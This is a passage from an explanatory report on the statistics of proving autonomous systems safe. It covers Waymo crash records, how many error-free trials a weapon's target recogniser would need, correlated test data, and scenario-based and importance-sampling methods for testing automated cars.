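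The first death occurred in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. The second death occurred in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and that another car then struck the rider and drove off.

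A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the data covers. An SUV hit a man crossing the street and threw him into a Waymo coming the other way. The Waymo had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour, and police found nobody at fault, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

None of the three crashes appears to have begun with an error by the Waymo. Dropping them from the count would still be unfair, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a blameless driver was hit.

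Two deaths when three were expected is no evidence of an improvement. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the national average, they would have a 42 per cent chance of two deaths or fewer. The distance driven is also slightly short of the 275 million miles required by RAND's test, which allows no deaths. A test planned in advance to allow two deaths would require about 578 million miles.

The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's figures count vehicles in crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the four areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would be expected to have about six such involvements over their mileage. The chance of two or fewer would be 6 per cent,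 which is suggestive but short of the usual standard of proof.

Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge fatalities separately, and groups them with serious injuries. The 95 per cent reduction in that category is weak evidence about deaths, because it rests on three crashes, which by Waymo's definition should include the two fatal ones. Among human drivers, about one in ten crashes in the category would be fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's proportion is really higher, but they don't support the idea that deaths have fallen by 95 per cent.

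More driving will narrow the uncertainty, but it will not solve the problem of changing software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each. At the fleet's mid-2026 pace of just over 4 million miles a week, a single version would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles.

### Objections to the comparison

**Easy roads.** Some analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) reports. Waymo replies that its benchmark comes from the same areas. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result still does not cover country roads or snow, which is rare in all these cities. The benchmark may also be an imperfect match within each city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8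 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may spend more time on slow streets, but no mileage figures by speed limit exist to test this.

A Waymo car in a confusing situation can request information from a person in a distant office. After one of the cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the design, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice.

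The crash rates are good evidence of whether the service as a whole is safer than human driving, but they cannot show how the cars would perform alone, because help was available throughout. This matters when using the record to judge a weapon that may lose contact with its operator.

Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This explains part of the lower injury rate. It cannot explain the 68 per cent reduction in crashes of every severity, or the lower rate of airbag releases, since airbags work in empty cars too.

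The IIHS researchers judged the crashes independently, but they had to rely on Waymo for the number of driverless miles. Overstated mileage would make every crash rate in both studies too low. An error of a few per cent would make little difference, however. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold for the IIHS result to disappear.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) points out that San Francisco had 26 traffic deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025. Waymo drives too small a share of the miles for city totals to test its effect. In 2024 its cars drove 13.5 million driverless miles in the San Francisco area, while human drivers covered about 10.5 billion on comparable roads.

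The article also argues, more convincingly, that safer cars can still add to the number of crashes if people use them instead of buses and trains. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent for this to happen, but that is the wrong calculation. On its own figures, 100 Waymo miles bring as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. Total crashes therefore fall only if those 100 miles replace more than 18 human ones, and Waymo gave Streetsblog no evidence that its passengers were giving up their own cars. Similarly, a target recogniser that makes fewer errors per strike could still add to the total number of errors if it leads commanders to order many more strikes.

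### Evidence that came after release

Very little of this evidence was available when Waymo decided to carry passengers without a driver. Human drivers would have averaged only one or two police-reported injury crashes over the driverless miles completed by the end of 2022, so even a record with no such crashes would have shown almost nothing. Waymo had to base its decisions on other grounds, including simulation and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car was safe enough for the planned use.

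A useful comparison with human drivers became possible about three years after the Phoenix service opened. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, analysed 7.14 million miles driven by the end of October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.80, or about 3 crashes over that distance instead of 20. Evidence about serious injuries required far more driving.

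Each new city also begins with little evidence of its own. Waymo (2026) reported no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have averaged 1.2 over the same distance, and would have had a 30 per cent chance of having none. The case for the cars' safety in Atlanta therefore depended partly on results from the earlier cities, and on the assumption that those results would apply there.

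Releasing the cars in stages also exposed faults that crash rates do not capture. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and Streetsblog reports that they continued to do so after a software update meant to fix the problem. An illegal pass that hurts nobody does not raise the crash rate, but it still puts children at risk. The Santa Monica collision led NHTSA (2026) to open an investigation covering about 3,067 cars.

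People can be hurt during a staged release, as happened with Waymo's former competitor Cruise. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise cars, but they did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not say whether its cars had been safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

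## How many trials would a target recogniser need?

Testers need 299 independent trials without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a target recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 non-targets for targets. A weapon programme could plausibly run that many, whereas the equivalent test for cars takes 275 million miles. But a rate of 1 in 100 may be far too high for a weapon. Trials from the same flight also tend to resemble each other, so they may not count as independent, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

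### Counting encounters instead of miles

A trial here is one encounter with a non-target, such as a bus, a tractor or a friendly vehicle.

The formula for clean miles also gives the number of error-free trials that testers need to rule out a false-target rate p:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299. The table gives the results for three rates, which are illustrations, not legal limits. The last column uses the earlier example of a weapon that meets 2,000 civilian vehicles at the edge of a city.

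| False-target rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials if one error is allowed | Average false targets among 2,000 civilian vehicles at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 0.2 |

A good recogniser can fail a test that allows no errors. If its true false-target rate is 0.1 per cent, ten times lower than the 299-trial test requires, it still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error and failing. Allowing one error reduces the chance of failing to 8 per cent but takes 174 more trials.

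### Why the smaller numbers give little comfort

The car figures are so much larger mainly because they concern a much rarer event. Suppose a car passes 100 other road users per mile (an invented figure). One death per 92 million miles is then one death per 9.2 billion encounters. The table's strictest test shows only that a recogniser makes fewer than one error per 10,000 encounters.

A car may also mislabel an object without causing harm, but a weapon that attacks whatever it labels as a target will attack every false target.

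With a false-target rate of 0.1 per cent, a weapon that examines 2,000 civilian vehicles has an 86 per cent chance of labelling at least one of them a target. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would require a false-target rate of about 1 in 200,000, and testers would need about 600,000 trials without a false target to demonstrate that rate.

### 10,000 images from 20 flights

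Testers could collect thousands of images quickly by flying the sensor over civilian vehicles. Suppose they keep 500 frames from each of 20 flights, and the recogniser makes no errors in the 10,000 images. If the images were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-target rate would be 0.03 per cent.

Frames from one flight share the same weather, sun angle and sensor calibration, and often show the same vehicles. A recogniser that correctly rejects a bus in one frame will probably reject it again a fraction of a second later, so the second frame adds little information.

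Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. For N images in groups of m, the *effective sample size* is approximately:

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 images carry about as much information as 196 independent ones (10,000 ÷ 50.9). The upper bound rises to about 1.5 per cent, roughly 50 times the bound for 10,000 independent images.

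Taking more frames per flight barely helps. At this correlation, 20 flights are equivalent to at most 200 independent trials, however many images they produce. With 500 frames per flight, testers would need 31 flights to match 299 independent trials and 305 flights to match 2,995.

The formula is approximate, and its accuracy depends on how the errors cluster. It works well if the recogniser is perfect on most flights but mislabels about 11 per cent of non-targets on a few bad ones, perhaps when the sun is low. Twenty clean flights then show only that no more than 14 per cent of flights are bad, which limits the overall error rate to about 1.6 per cent. If error rates instead follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between groups, the bound is about 0.4 per cent, still more than ten times the bound for independent images.

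Testers also have to get the value of ρ from another source, because a record without errors can't show whether errors cluster.

In their study of safety monitors for automated cars, Salako and Muhammad count each software decision as one observation, rather than each camera or lidar sample. They note that successive decisions may still be linked, and test how much this matters with a model in which each result can depend on the one before.

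In their example, an assessor wants to claim an error rate below 1 per cent. Assuming that the trials are independent gives the most optimistic answer. An assessor who doubts this assumption gains confidence at first as error-free results accumulate, but eventually starts to lose it, because a very long error-free run could mean that conditions stayed easy throughout. In that case, the run would be little evidence of how the software performs in harder conditions.

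### Conditions multiply

A recogniser's false-target rate also depends on the object in view, the background and the weather. Five kinds of non-target, four backgrounds and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations. Testing each one with 299 clean trials takes 17,940 in all.

If testers spread only 299 trials over all 60 combinations, each combination gets about five. Five trials without an error rule out only error rates above 45 per cent. All 299 trials together still support a claim about the average error rate, but only if the test matches the weapon's operational profile.

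Even 17,940 trials may not be enough. If the recogniser had an error rate of exactly 1 per cent in every combination, about three of the 60 would pass by luck. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence in all 60 results together need 706 clean trials for each combination, or 42,360 in total. A good recogniser, with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent in every combination, would still average 18 errors in 17,940 trials and fail in about 15 combinations.

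An experiment shows how an average can hide a weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained an object detector on a large collection of driving images, then sorted its results by weather and time of day.

| Conditions | People in the images | People detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
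| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

These errors are missed people, but the same problem arises with false targets. The people in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, so they hardly affect the average. They are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the 22 results are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it.

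Sorting the results helps only if the condition labels are right. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the foggy group, the detector appeared to perform better in fog. Even a small share of wrongly labelled results had a visible effect because there were so few real foggy-day results.

### How many live trials do weapon programmes get?

The StormBreaker is an American glide bomb that can use radar, infrared and laser sensors to find its target. It went through 138 developmental and operational flight tests before its approval for the F-15E fighter in September 2020, according to The Aviationist's *StormBreaker SDB II Achieves 100% Success Rate During F-35C Testing* (2024). Even if every flight had been an independent, error-free encounter with a non-target, the false-target rate could still have been as high as 2.1 per cent.

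They were not tests of that kind. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, gives details of one phase, in which F-15Es released 59 bombs between June 2018 and May 2019. Only 43 of the bombs used their main mode, which is primarily for moving targets in bad weather. The other 16 flew to set coordinates or a laser spot.

DOT&E counted 45 successes, 9 failures and 5 "no tests", which were releases it excluded from the score. These figures measure whether the bomb worked, not how often it would mistake a bus for a tank.

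The scoring involved judgement. The programme's scoring board had counted 11 failures and 3 "no tests". DOT&E reclassified two of the failures because the bombs had received faulty guidance from equipment that was not yet in service. In a test that allows no errors, one such decision could turn a fail into a pass.

More recent programmes have produced even fewer live results in a year:

- The US Navy fired five LRASM missiles, which use onboard sensors to locate and identify ships, in fiscal year 2024. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* describes a salvo of four and a later single shot, all in benign conditions.
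- StormBreaker had two successful operational tests from the F/A-18E/F and none from the F-35B or F-35C in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*.
- The AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks air-defence radars, succeeded in one of three live tests in fiscal 2025. The Navy then postponed further shots until it had fixed the problems, as DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* reports.

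Test ranges are a constraint as well as money. The AARGM-ER flies too far for most of them, and the radars and jamming it would face are hard to reproduce there. For one set of tests, the Navy and Air Force had to arrange for aircraft to fire the missile from one range at targets on another.

The shortage of data extends beyond missiles. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible". DOT&E published 28 evaluations of military systems that year and lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of them.

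### Logs that don't record the type of error

With so few trials, testers need to learn as much as possible from each error. DOT&E attributes three of the nine StormBreaker failures to "algorithm/seeker problems", but does not specify in its published summary whether the bomb chose the wrong object or failed to find the right one.

Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much difference this makes to two assessors, only one of whom knows whether each error is a false positive or a false negative. For their safety monitor, a false positive is a needless intervention and a false negative is a missed danger. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference to make a claim about the total error rate.

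In the main example, both assessors are 90 per cent sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. They also assume that neither type of error can be rarer than one in a million billion. The monitor then makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions.

The assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95 per cent confidence, about a thousand times as many as the assessor who doesn't. No weapon test could approach either number, but the difference between them matters for weapons too.

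The gap arises because two monitors with the same total error rate can make different kinds of error. Suppose the one observed error was a false positive. An assessor who knows this must consider that a good monitor's rare errors might almost all be false negatives. If so, a good monitor would hardly ever produce a false positive, and the observed error is strong evidence that this monitor is not good.

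An assessor who knows only that an error occurred, and not what kind, cannot draw this conclusion. A good monitor and a slightly worse one have nearly the same overall error rate, so a single error barely changes the odds that the monitor is the good one.

Conservative Bayesian inference can give an optimistic answer when the assessor leaves out the types of error. It guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor uses, and leaving out the types changes both. The result is then an average over the possible types, which can hide the worst case.

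Salako and Muhammad propose a way to handle logs that don't show whether each error was a false positive or a false negative. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of error types and uses the lowest result. Two unlabelled errors, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. When there are no errors, labelled and unlabelled logs give the same result.

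For a target recogniser, the simplest solution is to record false targets and missed targets separately from the start. Testers can then also set a stricter limit for false targets than for missed ones.

### Ways to stretch a few trials

In a captive-carry flight, an aircraft carries the weapon's sensor over a test area while the recogniser runs, without releasing the weapon. This suits false-target tests well, because testers need to know only which label the recogniser gives to a bus or tractor.

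The StormBreaker programme completed 20 rounds of these flights, with more than 2,260 runs against targets and 483 hours of sensor operation. If all 2,260 runs had instead been error-free encounters with non-targets, and results within each round had a correlation of 0.1, the runs would be equivalent to about 185 independent trials and would give an upper bound of 1.6 per cent.

Captive-carry tests rely on the sensor performing the same way on the aircraft as on a released weapon. StormBreaker's sensors ran for all 483 hours without a failure. But in the live releases, three of the nine failures involved the cover that protects the sensor dome and comes off in flight. In one case the cover hit the dome, and in the other two an electrical disturbance followed its ejection. Captive flights can supplement live releases, but some faults may appear only after release.

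Testers can also save trials by using a sequential test, in which they check the results as they arrive and can stop early. A recogniser with a 5 per cent false-target rate will make its second error after 40 trials on average, so if the test allows only one error, testers can usually reject the recogniser long before trial 473.

Stopping early to approve a recogniser requires more care. Suppose testers plan to approve a recogniser if it makes no errors in 299 trials, but they see one error and extend the test to 473 trials. A recogniser with a 1 per cent false-target rate now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

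A valid plan sets both stages in advance. For example, the recogniser could pass if it makes no errors in 340 trials. If it makes exactly one, it continues to trial 528 and passes if it makes no further errors. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 91 per cent chance of passing, and the test takes about 375 trials on average. The 473-trial test gives it a 92 per cent chance but takes about 460 trials on average, even if testers stop at the second error.

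The saving is therefore modest for a good recogniser, and it depends on the trials being independent and the software staying the same throughout the test.

DOT&E recommends designed experiments, in which testers choose conditions systematically, and combining results from separate events. If testers assume that each kind of object, background and weather makes recognition harder or easier by a fixed amount, a statistical model of the 60 combinations needs only 10 numbers instead of 60 separate error rates. A trial in snow then provides information about every combination that includes snow.

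This assumption fails if conditions interact. Fog and low sun may each cause few errors alone but many together. The method also needs some variation in the results, because a test with no errors cannot show which conditions are harder. Testers can partly avoid this problem by recording the recogniser's score for each object as well as its final label. They must then assume that scores near the threshold reliably predict errors.

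**Evidence from earlier versions.** As with cars, conservative Bayesian inference can take account of an earlier version's good record. If engineers begin 90 per cent sure that the false-target rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent, they need 76 clean trials instead of 299 to be 95 per cent sure that it is below 1 per cent. They need 296 if they begin 50 per cent sure, and 517 if they begin 10 per cent sure.

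A single error removes the advantage of using a prior belief. Suppose the engineers who were 90 per cent sure also assume that no recogniser can have a false-target rate below one in a million. After one error, they need about 990 trials in total, more than twice the 473 that a test would need if it allowed one error and used no prior belief.

The initial belief also has to apply to the new version. Retraining can make a recogniser better with tanks but worse with tractors, and a record from the desert may be weak evidence of how it will perform in a city. Zhao and colleagues show how to use earlier evidence when an automated car moves to a "less stressful" environment, but a weapon that moves from a test range to combat will usually face a more stressful one.

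## How does scenario-based testing try to replace mileage?

Most driving is uneventful, so a test fleet drives nearly all its miles in situations its cars already handle well. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose difficult situations and test the car in them, mostly in simulation. They can find dangerous failures this way with far fewer runs. They can also estimate how often the car will fail in service, but only if they know how often each situation occurs there.

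### From a sentence to a test

Engineers can describe a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, at four levels of detail. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out these levels. The figures in this example are invented.

1. *Functional scenario.* This is a description in ordinary words: "A car drives along a city street. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and crosses in front of it."
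2. *Abstract scenario.* This puts the same content into a form that software can read. It lists the objects (street, car, van, pedestrian), their relations (the van stands between the car and the pedestrian) and the order of events (the pedestrian starts to walk when the car comes within a certain distance). A shared vocabulary ensures that "van" means the same thing in every file.
3. *Logical scenario.* This gives each quantity a range. The car travels at 15 to 30 miles per hour, the pedestrian comes into view 5 to 40 metres ahead, and walks at 1 to 3 metres per second. Engineers may also state how likely each value is.
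4. *Concrete scenario.* This fixes every value, so that testers can run it. The car travels at 25 miles per hour and the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, walking at 1.5 metres per second.

Small changes in the values can decide the result. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 25 miles per hour it needs about 14.5 metres to stop, so in the concrete scenario above it reaches the pedestrian's path at about 13 miles per hour. At 20 miles per hour it stops with almost 2 metres to spare.

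A scenario description leaves out the result because different cars may respond differently. Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend in *SCEML* keeping the pass and fail criteria separate from the scenario, so that testers can use it for many systems. Since 2020, a common file format, OpenSCENARIO, has helped testers share scenarios between simulators.

One logical scenario can produce a huge number of concrete ones. Even with only one pedestrian and one van, testers get 12,096 combinations if they vary the car's speed in steps of 1 mile per hour, the distance in steps of 1 metre and the walking speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second. Adding ten levels of light and five shades of clothing raises the total to 604,800.

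### Where the scenarios come from

Recorded driving supplies realistic values for a scenario's parameters. Software can search a fleet's recordings for pedestrians who emerge from behind vehicles, then measure how far they were from the car and how fast they walked. The recordings also show how common each value is, but they contain few dangerous moments.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses real crashes to guide simulated ones, because existing simulations of dangerous traffic can misrepresent how people behave, how vehicles move and which situations are common. Crash records are also biased, because they leave out the times when a pedestrian stepped into the road and no crash followed.

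**Expert analysis** can cover events that nobody has recorded. Guidance from the French transport ministry's infrastructure and transport directorate, DGITM (2023), says that a scenario catalogue should reflect the situations a car can reasonably be expected to meet within its operating conditions, including foreseeable unsafe behaviour by other people, such as driving the wrong way or crossing suddenly. The car does not have to avoid every resulting collision, because no car travelling at 25 miles per hour could stop for a pedestrian who appears 3 metres ahead.

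Germany's PEGASUS project combined these sources for motorway driving. Between 2016 and 2019, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes developed a shared method for turning recordings and expert knowledge into a database of logical scenarios and dividing the tests between simulation, tracks and roads. ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, sets out a framework for scenario-based testing and groups difficulties by whether they affect the car's perception, the surrounding traffic or control of the vehicle. The van scenario involves both perception and traffic, because the van blocks the view and the pedestrian then moves into the car's path.

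**Search algorithms** look for failures automatically. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested the planning software of Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They combined driving tasks, such as turning right at traffic lights, with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles based on ISO 34502. The search then went through these steps:

1. Start with a simple scenario and make many copies, each with a small random change to the other vehicles' behaviour.
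2. Run every copy in a simulator and check whether the car collides, gets stuck or fails to reach its destination.
3. Score each run by how close it came to one of these failures.
4. Keep the highest-scoring scenarios, change them again and repeat.

The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. They wrote fixes for four of these causes, after which the related failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

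About 2.5 per cent of the tests produced a hazard, but this percentage does not measure how often Apollo would fail on the road. The algorithm deliberately searched for hazardous situations, so a better search would have produced a higher percentage from the same software.

Search methods also work on commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to a self-driving truck system and found rare failures where random simulation found none.

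Language models can now write scenarios too. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that does this for autonomous machines. One model generates a scenario from the machine's requirements and a description of its surroundings, a second model critiques it, and a simulator runs the revised version. The system then either varies a scenario that came close to failure or generates a new one. It runs on a laptop, so small companies can afford it.

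### The United Nations rules

Regulators do not rely on scenarios alone. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the standards body ASAM, lists the six elements of the UN approach in ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*. Applied to the pedestrian and the van, they would work roughly like this:

| Element | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | A description of the case and its parameter ranges |
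| Simulation | Thousands of combinations of speed, distance and light |
| Track tests | A few dozen runs with a real car, a real van and a dummy pedestrian |
| Road tests | Evidence of how the car passes parked vans in ordinary traffic |
| Audit | A check on whether the company looked for such cases systematically |
| In-service monitoring | Reports of collisions and near misses after release |

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two sets of rules, with the same technical requirements, for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that it poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring it after release.

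The first set is a global technical regulation, which countries apply through their own national rules. It entered the UN's Global Registry on 24 June 2026 with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and seven others, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The second set, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under an agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the June vote. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

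In March 2026, Japan's representative explained that both sets of rules rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Scenario results are therefore evidence within a larger argument, and someone has to judge how much they prove.

Officials are still working out how to do this. In October 2026, experts held their first workshop on applying the rules. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them.

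### The arithmetic of accelerated testing

*Importance sampling* can both find failures and show how common they are, whereas a search can only find them. Testers make dangerous scenarios more common in tests than in real traffic, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate.

Let P(x) be the natural probability of scenario x, and let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. The overall failure probability, θ, is the sum of P(x) × I(x) over all scenarios. Testers draw n scenarios from a different distribution, Q, and calculate:

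estimate of θ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)

The ratio P ÷ Q is the scenario's *weight*. If the sampler makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it is in traffic, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if Q gives every scenario in which the car can fail a probability above zero.

Suppose that a failure has a natural probability of one in a million per scenario. Estimating this to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 96 failures, as it did for deaths in the RAND calculation. With random draws, the number of scenarios is:

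n = 96 × (1 − 0.000001) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 96 million

Now suppose that the sampler makes the failure occur one time in ten, and that every failing scenario has the same weight, 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.00001. The probability in the formula becomes 0.1:

n = 96 × (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 860

The testers see about 86 failures in 860 runs. Each failure is given a weight of 0.00001, so the estimated failure rate is 86 × 0.00001 ÷ 860, or one in a million. They reach the same precision with over 100,000 times fewer runs.

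Ideally, every failing scenario has the same weight. This requires the sampler to raise the probability of each one by the same factor, which means knowing in advance where the car fails. A sampler that misses one kind of failure can give a badly misleading result.

For example, suppose that half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from pedestrians behind vans, and the sampler makes these failures occur in one run in ten. The other half comes from an unexpected problem with reflections, which causes a failure in only 1 in 100,000 of the sampler's runs. In 860 runs, the testers have a less than 1 per cent chance of seeing the reflection failure, so they will usually estimate the risk at about half its true size, and the estimate will look precise. If the reflection failure does occur once, its weight is so large that this single run raises the estimate to more than 50 times the true value.

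A sampler that concentrates on dramatic events may rarely include the ordinary driving in which most crashes occur. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The method also depends on P. If pedestrians step out from behind vans ten times as often as the testers assumed, the true contribution of these failures is ten times the estimate, however many runs the testers complete.

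### From single scenarios to simulated traffic

In moving traffic, a scenario is a long series of decisions by many road users. The sampler can change the probability of any decision, and the scenario's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the sampler makes a driver cut in 100 times as often as in real traffic and a pedestrian then step out 1,000 times as often, a resulting crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. Changing the probability of every decision would make the weights vary wildly, so designers try to change probabilities only at moments when a crash is possible.

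In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues used AI to teach simulated road users when to create danger for the car under test. They left uneventful moments out of the training data so that the rare, informative ones stood out. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated or track driving would have.

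Feng also worked on the later study by Liu and colleagues, which combines accelerated testing with a fixed set of scenarios. Neither part requires access to the car's software, so an independent tester could run both.

The fixed part is similar to a human driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes 14 basic skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Each skill has many test cases with different levels of risk. Testers run every case three times because the same car may behave differently on each attempt.

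In the other part, the car drives through simulated traffic modelled on recordings of real roads. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent, and weighting the results corrects for this to give a crash rate. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), includes three dangerous cases found this way, as well as runs with a physical car at the University of Michigan's test track.

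Driving through traffic can reveal behaviour that a fixed scenario misses. If the van test always starts with the car at 25 miles per hour, it measures only how well the car brakes, not whether it would have slowed down before reaching the van, as a careful driver would. Liu and colleagues therefore also want to measure whether a car avoids getting into danger, for example by staying out of other drivers' blind spots, and whether its reactions endanger others, for example by braking so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

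### Why coverage gives no failure rate

Testers who don't use importance sampling or a similar method need another way to decide when they have run enough scenarios. Many use *coverage*, the share of items on some list that the tests have reached. Kim and colleagues, for instance, report that their tests ran 84 per cent of the functions in Apollo's planning software and 63 per cent of its decision branches.

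Zhao and colleagues argue that coverage cannot serve as a stopping rule by itself. The list of items to cover depends on arbitrary choices. Testers who divide the distance to the pedestrian into 5-metre steps will reach full coverage much sooner than those who use 1-metre steps, although the car is the same. Even full coverage shows only that the tests reached every item, not how much risk remains.

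To calculate the remaining risk, testers need two numbers for each class of scenario: how often the car fails in it (θᵢ) and how often the class occurs in use (pᵢ). The overall failure probability is:

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

The table applies this to encounters between a car and a pedestrian, using invented figures. The failure rates are the same in both districts, and only the frequencies differ.

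| Class of encounter | Failure rate | Frequency in a quiet suburb | Frequency in a delivery district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 1 in 100,000 | 98.9% | 90% |
| Pedestrian behind a van, dry daylight | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| Pedestrian behind a van, rain at night | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **about 1 in 25,000** | **about 1 in 2,000** |

The tests cover every class in both districts, yet the car is 12 times as likely to fail in a delivery-district encounter as in a suburban one. In the suburb, half the risk comes from a class that accounts for one encounter in a thousand.

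Some researchers deliberately ignore how often each scenario occurs. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, which avoids collecting large amounts of traffic data. The result can show where a car is weak, but by the paper's own equations, the crash rate is this measure weighted by the probability of each scenario. A car that is dangerous in 5 per cent of the space may therefore crash less often than one that is dangerous in 2 per cent, if the scenarios in its 5 per cent rarely occur.

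The same reasoning applies to fixing faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing ten of these prevents one failure every 500 years, while fixing one 5-year bug prevents one every five years, or 100 times as many. A search that finds more faults than road driving does may therefore still improve safety less, because the faults it finds may rarely cause failures.

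### When random driving finds more

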